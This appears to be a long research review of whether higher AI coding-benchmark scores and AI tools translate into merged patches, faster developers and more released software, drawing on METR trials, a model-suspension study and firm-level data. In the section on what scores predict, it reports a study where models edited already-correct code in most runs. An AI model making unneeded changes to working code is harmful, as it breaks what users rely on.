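Benchmarks with other tasks or stricter rules give much lower scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode, which requires solutions to meet maintainers' standards. The best agents solved fewer than 30% of SWE-Marathon's very long tasks in June. Fable 5.1 came first in September with 38.8% in Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which uses private company code. However, that benchmark has only ten tasks, and Specific Labs has its own products to promote.

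### Maintainers' reviews of patches that passed

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a study in which four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The patches covered 95 tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told which patches came from people.

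The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them years before. Some of their rejections of AI patches must therefore reflect changed standards or one reviewer's taste. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its corrected rate is 50%.

Before the correction, the models' test scores were on average 35 percentage points higher than the share of tasks on which maintainers would merge their patches. The correction reduced the gap to 24 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

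Some rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not properly fix the problem. The patches often needed more than finishing touches. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Even by this lower standard, the models' results were about half their test scores.

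The human patches had an advantage because their writers had usually revised them after reviewers commented, while each agent had one attempt. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable patches. An agent given the maintainer's comments might fix many of the problems in minutes, but the maintainer would still have to write the comments and read the new version. The review also favoured the agents in one respect, because METR told maintainers not to reject patches for lacking new tests.

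The size of the gap is uncertain. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, which had two reviewers, and 43 for pytest, which had one, so a single strict reviewer may have widened the average gap considerably. All five models are much weaker than those of late 2026. METR found weak signs that the gap was growing, but these largely disappeared when it excluded GPT-5, the only one of the five that did not lead the benchmark at release.

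Maintainers would sometimes accept a patch that fails the tests. They reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and would have accepted one patch, for one task. That share is far below the share of unfair tests in OpenAI's audit, but METR did not choose the patches at random, and a test can be unfair even if no patch in a small sample is good.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In METR's study, maintainers judged patches for old tasks from the benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined work that developers chose themselves.

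Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive forced the company to withdraw it from all customers, and access returned on 1 July. Most users went back to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. The timing did not depend on any developer's skill or project, so comparing the periods with and without Fable 5 is much better than comparing people who choose different models.

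Claude Code can record the model's name in a pull request. Hua used these records on the code-hosting website GitHub to find 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and whose pull requests never named Fable 5. For each request, Hua checked whether someone merged it within seven days. Hua then used a difference-in-differences model to compare the periods when Fable 5 was available with the period when it was suspended, allowing for lasting differences between developers and for changes that affected everyone on the same day.

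The developers named Fable 5 in 82% of their Claude requests before the suspension, 1% during it and 27% in the two weeks after access returned, but their merge rate hardly changed.

Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades between April and September, such as the one from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. These involved 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher than the old ones, but the developers chose when to switch.

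| Measure | Change with access to Fable 5 (95% interval) | Change after upgrades (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests merged within seven days | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Requests merged within an hour | 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8) | +0.8 points (−2.1 to +3.8) |
| Requests merged per developer per week | no reliable comparison | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |
| Requests that failed an automatic check | no reliable comparison | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |

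None of these changes was statistically significant. Hua repeated the suspension analysis in many ways, and the only significant result was a gain of 3.6 points in the version that weighted every developer equally and included all their requests.

The data are noisy. As a check, Hua compared the two weeks before Fable 5's release with the period when it was suspended. Fable 5 was unavailable in both periods, so the difference should have been about zero. It was −2.6 points, larger than the main effect, though it too could be due to chance.

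### How far the merge rate could have risen

The merge rate was already so high that even a much better model could barely have raised it. In the week before the upgrades, 95% of requests were merged within seven days. During the suspension, the rate for all of the Fable 5 users' requests was about 92%, so a better model could have raised it by at most about 8 percentage points.

On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 failed 30.8% of tasks and the newer Fable 5 failed 20.0%, about 35% fewer. If Fable 5 also reduced unmerged requests by 35%, the merge rate on work done with it would rise by 0.35 × 8.2, or 2.9 points. Availability raised the share of requests for which developers used Fable 5 by only about 54 percentage points, so access would raise their overall merge rate by about 1.5 points. Hua's estimate was 1.4 points. The suspension result is therefore about as consistent with the benchmark gain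 carrying over in full as with no gain in the merge rate.

The upgrades are harder to explain this way. The same calculation predicts a rise of 0.7 to 2.6 points for each, but the upper end of Hua's combined interval is only 0.2, or 0.9 after subtracting the change among developers who did not switch. This is evidence that higher scores did not lead to more merging, unless most unmerged requests failed for reasons no model could change, such as a developer abandoning an idea.

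Merging was also a very weak test of quality. In a sample of 2,019 requests, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical request was open for less than half an hour. METR's maintainers judged whether someone else's code was good enough for their project, while most of Hua's developers were accepting code they had just asked for. If Fable 5 wrote cleaner patches, this measure would probably not have shown it.

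Hua points out that some of the other measures had more room to rise. About a quarter of requests took longer than an hour to merge, so the share merged within an hour could have grown, and the number merged per week has no upper limit. Neither increased significantly. But the interval for weekly requests includes a gain of 10%, which would be well worth paying for, and each request counts the same however much work it contains. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 changed code throughout a 50-million-line program in a day, a job that would have taken a team over two months. In Hua's data, such a job might count as only a few requests.

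Hua favors the explanation that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model can already do. The length of their descriptions, the number of files they mentioned and the share of new features did not change clearly after the upgrades, which suggests that they kept asking for the same kinds of work. Developers may need more time to discover which harder tasks a new model can handle. The first period with Fable 5 lasted three days, and for part of the second, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it.

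Only about 1% of merged Claude Code requests name the model in the description, although requests that name it were merged at about the same rate as other Claude Code requests. Hua did not measure how long developers spent on each task, so a model that saved them an hour on every request without changing the number of requests would appear to have no effect.

### What a difference in scores predicts

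On the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. A rise that large reflects a real change in ability, even if weak tests and leaked answers account for some of it. METR's maintainers also preferred later Claude models. For each model, METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which the model had an even chance of producing an acceptable patch. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length rose from 2 minutes to 8 by the maintainers' standard and from 4 minutes to 50 by the tests alone. The test results correctly showed that the models had improved but overstated by how much, although these estimates are rough because most of the tasks are short.

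Scores are less useful for choosing between models with similar scores. In METR's sample, 61 of GPT-5's patches and 63 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's passed the tests, yet maintainers found GPT-5's code to be of substantially lower quality. Rankings also depend on the subject. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's overall index but was behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two that led the index by then.

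A benchmark also cannot predict behaviour that it never tests. Every SWE-bench task needs a change to the code, but many real bug reports describe a misunderstanding or something that a colleague has already fixed. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models bug reports for code that already contained the correct fix. The models edited the correct code in 60 to 90% of runs. None of the four was among the best models of late 2026, but the usual scores do not measure whether newer models have improved in this respect.

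Merge rates can also mislead buyers. When Hua combined all requests from seven days in July and August, those made with Opus 4.8 had a merge rate 2.6 points higher than those made with Fable 5. Among requests from the same developer on the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and could have been chance. Most of the gap in the combined data came from differences in who used each model and which projects they worked on.

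A higher score is therefore a fair reason to expect a model to solve more of the well-described problems that tests can check. Whether it gets more work accepted depends on how often a team's current model fails, and why. A team that already merges 95% of its requests has little to gain on those tasks, however large the difference in scores. It would learn more by listing and trying the new model on jobs that its current model got wrong or that nobody thought worth giving it.

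## How much faster are developers with AI, and do they know?

Randomized trials that time developers' work can show whether a coding tool makes them faster or slower, which merge rates cannot. The early trials found large time savings. In 2025, METR found that AI slowed down a group of experienced developers, although they believed it had sped them up.

### How the trials differ

In GitHub's 2022 trial of its Copilot tool, Peng and colleagues (2023) gave developers one prepared task, writing a very basic web server in JavaScript. All the developers could see the automatic tests the server had to pass. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without. In their report on METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out that most software work is not like this task, and that the model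 had probably seen a lot of similar code in training.

In Google's internal trial, Paradis and colleagues (2024) also gave everyone a set task, but a complex one of the kind large companies deal with. They tested three AI features, according to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026).

Cui and colleagues followed 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs. Those with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

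| Who ran the trial | Developers and tasks | Knew the code already | Outcome | AI tools | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, which sells Copilot | Developers of varied experience; one prepared task | No, they wrote a new program | Time | Copilot, with a model weaker than GPT-4 | 55.8% less time |
| Google, on its own engineers | One complex prepared task | No | Time | Three features; models not named | 21% less time |
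| Cui and colleagues, at Microsoft (GitHub's owner), Accenture and a Fortune 100 company | 4,867 developers; their normal work | Yes | Pull requests | Copilot, with a model weaker than GPT-4 | 26% more requests |
| METR, first trial | 16 developers; 246 tasks in their own projects | Yes, for five years on average | Time | Mostly Cursor with Claude models, February to June 2025 | 19% more time (confidence interval 2% to 39% more) |

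The results are easier to compare in the same measure. If a task takes 55.8% less time, a developer can do 1/(1 − 0.558), or about 2.3, times as many in the same hours. If developers complete 26% more requests in the same hours, each request takes 1 − 1/1.26, or about 21%, less time. The field trial is therefore consistent with Google's result if the requests stayed the same size. Another trial, by Gambacorta and colleagues (2024), found 55% more output, but it measured output in lines of code.

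The average of 26% also covers large differences between companies and between developers. Estimates of the rise in weekly pull requests ranged from 12.9 to 21.8% at Microsoft and from 7.5 to 8.7% at Accenture. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that junior developers gained the most, while senior developers who knew their code well showed little or no measurable gain.

Studies without random assignment are also hard to combine. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes in the literature, while a typical study used only five. They concluded that AI assistants can help but that the evidence does not support a simple answer for every setting.

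### METR's first trial

METR's trial used real tasks and developers who knew the code. The developers listed their tasks before METR randomly assigned AI to some of them, so nobody could make AI look better by splitting a task into several small ones afterwards.

The 16 developers had made an average of about 1,500 commits to their project. The projects were about ten years old, with more than 1.1 million lines of code and strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

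Each developer listed bug reports, feature requests and other jobs they wanted to do anyway, and broke up anything longer than two hours if possible. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. After finishing a task, they submitted the code for review, made any changes the reviewer requested and reported how long they had spent before and after the review. They also recorded their screens.

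The effect of AI is

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI barred) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, after a correction for differences in difficulty. The raw difference was 34%, but judging by the developers' own forecasts, the 136 tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder than the 110 others.

### What the developers believed

Before the coin toss, the developers forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%. After the trial, they put the reduction at 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further from the measured result. The 34 economists expected a reduction of 39%, and the 54 machine learning experts expected 38%.

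A developer can easily make this mistake because nobody does the same task twice from the same starting point, so the time it would have taken without AI has to be guessed. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A developer who uses AI and believes it saved 20% of the time must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it (119/0.8), which is about 50% too high.

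The developers were wrong about how AI affected their task times, but they were much better at judging which tasks would take longer than others. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

The screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the results and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort. This may have made the work feel faster, although the trial did not test this directly.

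### Possible causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other nine. They warned that the trial was too small to establish any single explanation reliably.

Overconfidence is one of the five, and it helps explain how an optional tool could slow developers down. They could have stopped using AI at any time, but they did not know it was making them slower.

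They also knew their projects extremely well, which left AI less to contribute. AI slowed them down more on kinds of tasks they had done before and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One developer who was new to Git hooks, which run commands automatically when someone saves a change, thought AI had saved three hours. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of a project, said an agent could not do better there.

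The projects' size and unwritten rules made the work harder for AI. It edited the wrong places or removed a line that looked unnecessary but supported an old data format. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of the developers read every line AI wrote, and more than half often had to make major changes to it. Reviewing and cleaning up this code took about 9% of their time on tasks with AI.

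The evidence was less clear on whether developers used AI too much because they were in an experiment. Several said they sometimes had, but those who used it as they normally would were slowed by a similar amount. It was also unclear whether developers did more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work with AI, though this could be chance, and those who reported expanding their tasks were slowed less than the rest. Waiting for the model took only 4% of their time. The first versions of their pull requests seemed similar in quality with and without AI.

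The choice and order of tasks might also explain the result. The tasks were shorter than the developers' usual work, and developers decided when to do each one, so they might have saved the AI tasks for when they were tired. Becker and colleagues also could not rule out that better prompts, or more computing for each answer, would have produced a gain.

The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed by about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is evidence against the common suspicion that the developers were slowed because they did not know how to use Cursor, though skills that take hundreds of hours to learn could still make a difference.

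The researchers found evidence against several technical explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI, which suggests that an unfamiliar editor was not the cause. Developers broke the ban on AI in only 3 of 54 recordings, and when AI was allowed they mostly used leading models of the time. The results were similar when the researchers used another measure of time, changed the statistical method or left out developers who had accidentally dropped tasks.

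### Objections to the first trial

One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the submitted tasks were not a fair sample of the work. This developer held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended jobs, which AI might have helped with more, were also hard to describe for the trial. The participant thought it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later.

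The selection of tasks limits what the trial shows about the developers' whole working week, but it does not explain why they were slower on the tasks they submitted or why they thought they were faster on them.

*modelling variation in the metr uplift study* objects that METR's interval of 2% to 39% covers only chance variation within one trial, while another trial with different developers and projects might have a different true effect. A single trial cannot show how much the true effect varies between trials, so the reanalysis used estimates of this variation from collections of medical and economic trials. If trials of AI tools vary as much as the economic ones, the average effect could be anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. The probability that the average effect was a slowdown ranged from 66% to 79%, depending on the assumptions.

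The estimate for the developers in METR's study hardly changed in the reanalysis. The result is therefore fairly good evidence about similar developers using the same tools, but weak evidence about programmers in general. Becker and colleagues likewise did not claim that most developers were slower with AI, and wrote that their results were consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

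### The second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer.

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
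|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Ten who returned, from August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both new intervals are consistent with no effect. Bowley (2026) warned in *METR’s developer productivity research* that people were nevertheless citing the update as proof of an 18% productivity gain.

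METR (2026) considered the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

Among the developers who took part, 30 to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some also left tasks unfinished after being randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest tasks only when they can't use AI, the remaining tasks make work without AI look faster than it is.

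Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often did something else while an agent worked. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes describing a new credit check, works on another job for 40 minutes, and then spends ten minutes reviewing the agent's code. The task takes 60 minutes from start to finish but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. If it would have taken 50 minutes by hand, AI increased the time by 20% or cut it by 60%, depending on which time the developer reports.

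METR still thought that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year before. It based this on conversations with participants and on its view that refusals and withheld tasks had made the measured gain too small. The estimates moved in the same direction, but METR called them only very weak evidence of how much the effect had grown. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, so differences between them and the other six could also explain part of the change.

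### How refusals change the average

A small example shows how strong this kind of selection can be. Suppose 100 developers do equal amounts of work. AI saves 60 of them 10% of their time and the other 40 half of it. The true average saving is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%.

The developers who gain most have the best reason to refuse a trial that takes AI away for half of their tasks.

| Who refuses | Developers who save 10% | Developers who save 50% | Average saving in the trial |
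|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 40 | 26% |
| 30 of the 40 who gain most | 60 | 10 | 16% |
| All 40 who gain most | 60 | 0 | 10% |

Tossing a coin for each task makes the comparison fair for the people in the trial, so 16% is the right answer for those 70 developers. But the trial still does not measure the effect on the 30 who stayed away. Selection can even reverse the result. If AI slowed the first 60 developers by 5% instead, the true average would be a saving of 17%, but a trial without the other 40 would find a slowdown.

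The example assumes that the people who refuse are right about how much time AI saves them. Developers in METR's first trial expected to save time but took longer, so this assumption may be wrong. If the 40 who refused saved no time, the true average would be 6%, and the trial's 10% would be too high.

Some evidence suggests that developers' expectations were partly right by late 2025. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% for the whole second trial and 12% for the tasks on which developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The tasks developers withheld probably resembled the second group, so leaving them out would have lowered the average. But if the gain on those tasks was also 12%, including them could not have raised the average above 12%. A much larger true effect would require bigger gains on the withheld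 tasks, as with the job that took two hours instead of 20, or among the people who refused to join.

### Trials in which nobody has to give up AI

METR considered several new designs, including shorter trials with higher pay and trials in which each person uses AI for every task or for none. It also considered giving everyone the same task, as GitHub had done in its Copilot trial.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot of that last design. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a language model. Participants were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast.

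Everyone in the pilot had a good model, so nobody had to refuse to take part for fear of losing AI. But the pilot compared two models and had no group without AI, so it does not show how much time either model saved over working by hand. It also covered only one task, which had an easily measured goal. A model that is very good at making programs run faster may save less time when the wholesaler's staff cannot agree on a credit rule.

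Offering AI to people who don't yet use it is another way to avoid refusals. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial among researchers who had not adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code. Over six months they started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but did not submit or post more papers.

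This design measures the effect of offering the tool, which can be much smaller than the effect of using it. In the group with free access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% in the control group, so the offer changed the behaviour of only about seven people in a hundred on that task. People who had not adopted agents by March 2026 may also have had less to gain from them than early adopters. Anthropic found that early adopters produced more research than non-adopters, but the early adopters may already have been more productive before they had agents.

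### What self-reports can show

Surveys can reach far more people than a trial, and they don't require anyone to work without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The survey also asked in three ways how AI changed the value of their work, and the median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value they would have produced without it.

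Both answers could be accurate. METR (2026) illustrates why with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Documents and pull requests each take an hour, and the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests.

The work the engineer did in a day before AI now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The work the engineer does in a day with AI would have taken 12 hours without it, a gain of 50%. The gain in value normally lies between these figures, because the engineer chose to do more requests only once they took less time. If value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

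The differences grow as AI gets faster. If a request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the same method gives a gain of 67% on the old work, 124% in value and 200% on the new work. The engineer could truthfully report being three times as fast while producing 2.2 times as much value. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, such as an elaborate dashboard the project doesn't need.

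People can answer a well-worded question truthfully and still be wrong. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have made them too cautious. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample probably did not represent technical workers in general.

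Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have similar weaknesses. Those in its reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and a later one for its Mythos model was a Slack poll of 130 people. The respondents also work for the company that sells the tool. METR suspects that they compared their current tasks with the time the same tasks would take without AI. In the example, that comparison gives 200% when the gain in value is 124%. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers as well as the people doing the work.

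A company cannot correct its developers' estimates of their speedup by subtracting a standard amount. METR knew of only one study that had compared believed and measured speedup for the same people and the same outcome, which was its own first trial of 16 developers. They overestimated their speedup by about 40 percentage points, but that figure may not apply to other people or to later tools.

Self-reports are more useful for finding out how people work and what a measurement has missed. METR learned that developers were withholding tasks from its second trial only because it asked them; the timing data could not have revealed it. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and Williams, 2026) draws on 2,989 survey responses and interviews with 11 developers at the bank BNY Mellon. Survey respondents disagreed about how useful the tools were, and the interviews revealed six aspects of productivity, some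 of which become visible only in the long term.

Asking the same people the same questions again can also help show a trend, as long as their errors stay about the same. METR's respondents put the value of their work with AI at 1.3 times the unaided level for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. But they gave both answers in 2026, so the first relied on memory. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027 with what they report then.

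For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team spent 11 weeks comparing staff surveys with the performance of Anthropic's models, the computing power used in training, staffing data and about 15 interviews. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports the team's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis). The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

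## Does faster coding produce more finished software?

A company that buys coding agents may not get more working features or more releases, even if its developers write code much faster, because other people still have to check, approve and release the code. Two large studies from 2026, one inside companies and one of public projects on GitHub, followed the work beyond the coding stage. Both found much larger gains at the start of the process than at the end.

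### Agents at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, whose software shows companies what their engineering teams are doing. The records cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They include code changes, tasks, calendars, staff data and use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, so the researchers could follow work from the first saved code to the finished task.

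The firms adopted AI at different times, so a difference-in-differences analysis could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. Before adopting a tool, a firm usually runs security and legal checks and a small pilot. Chen and Stratton argue that the time this takes varies for reasons that have little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

| Measure | Change after adopting AI assistants | Change after adopting agents |
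|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more, which could be chance | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more, which could be chance | 23% more |
| Completed issues and projects | No significant change | No significant change |

An issue here is a task in a planning system such as Jira, and it counts as complete once its code is in the working product. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed issues, but a smaller gain is possible. At a firm with 100 engineers, a 12% gain would equal the output of 12 more engineers, which could easily justify the price of the tools. It would still be only about half the increase in pull requests.

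Firms did not clearly use the time saved to cut staff either. For agents, Chen and Stratton could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment. Their estimate for engineering employment was less precise, so they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

These figures are averages for whole firms, including employees who seldom used the tools, so the effect on regular users was probably larger. Jellyfish itself advertises a much bigger difference on its platform, where companies in the top quarter for AI adoption had twice as many pull requests as low adopters. Heavier use may explain some of the difference, but Jellyfish compared different firms, and those that use AI most may have been more productive before they had it.

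### How review becomes a bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. In their model, AI affects both the amount and the quality of the code developers produce. Extra code gives reviewers more to read, and worse code takes them longer to approve.

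In a hypothetical example of how the two effects combine, a team opens 20 pull requests a week and its reviewers have 20 hours to check them.

| Situation | Requests opened | Review hours per request | Review hours available | Requests finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |
| More code of the same quality | 25 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |
| More code that needs more correction | 25 | 1.2 | 20 | 17 |
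| The same, with five hours moved from coding to review | 25 | 1.2 | 25 | 21 |

In the last case, the team opens 25% more requests but finishes only about 4% more. This is also the most realistic case, since few teams would let unreviewed code accumulate for months while their developers had time to spare.

Dubach cites similar figures from the analytics company Faros AI, which studied more than 10,000 developers in June 2025. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. Their reviews took 91% longer, and measures of the whole organisation's software delivery did not change. These teams may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to AI.

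Not every change in code review is due to agents. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents came into use there. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same thing happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so looking only at the first group would have made a general trend look like an effect of agents. The clearest change associated with agents was that developers' pull request descriptions became 77% longer. Testing also improved slightly.

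Reviews became faster in the projects Awan studied, while Chen and Stratton found that reviews at adopting firms became slower relative to those at other firms. Both results can be true, because reviews could be getting faster everywhere but less so among adopters. Companies may also review code more strictly than the projects Awan studied. Permissive reviewing is another way to deal with a backlog, but it lets more faults reach users.

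### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task unsupervised and then submit a pull request.

The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI privately. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For autonomous agents, it counts only the agent's own output, as a percentage of the developer's output before adoption.

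| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

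MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, published in September 2026, summarised this as 180% more coding activity, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These totals add together effects from different groups of developers, so they are less certain than the figures in the separate columns.

The largest drop is from lines to files. Long-winded code written by agents may explain some of it, but autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion, shows a similar drop. Developers also did not just split their work into smaller commits, since the average lines per commit did not fall.

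The next largest drop, from pull requests to projects, is harder to interpret. A developer who works twice as fast on the wholesaler's order system has no reason to work on twice as many systems, so staying with one project is not a sign of a bottleneck.

Releases are better evidence of finished work, but the researchers had to leave out most of the sample because those developers had made no release in the weeks before adoption. Developers who release software are probably busier than average, and supervised agents raised commits by only 62% among the busiest quarter of developers. That is still about three times the increase in releases. The gain in releases was 29% for Claude Code users and close to zero for users of GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex, although Claude Code may have attracted more skilled developers.

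People often adopt a tool when they start a busy period, which could make any tool look effective. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis for two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, and adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, was followed by a 23% increase. The effects of AI tools were much larger at every stage.

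### Why most of the gain disappears on the way

Demirer and colleagues explain these results with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor *A* and the human effort stays the same, this stage's output grows by a factor of

(*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* is the weight of the previous stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra output from that stage can replace human effort at this one. If *σ* is close to zero, doubling the amount of code adds almost nothing to output unless the amount of review also doubles.

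The paper's best fit to the autocomplete results was *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, so *ρ* = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and applying the formula once for each later stage gives these predictions.

| Output | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests opened | 19% | 11% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% |
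| Releases | 9.1% | 10.2% |

With the same values, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5%, so autocomplete would already have delivered nearly all the gain possible from faster typing. This limit is stricter than the one from the earlier formula for total speed-up, which gives the same limit for a single stage as this model does when *σ* is one half.

The researchers chose the two values to match these results, so the close fit is not independent support for the model. They call the exercise suggestive. The model is more informative about agents. When the researchers assumed supervised agents only increase the lines of code written, the model underestimated the gains in files, commits and pull requests by about two thirds. This suggests agents also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow as tools take over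 more of those stages.

### More apps, but no more use

The researchers also checked whether more software was reaching the public. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Google's Play Store recovered modestly from a long decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

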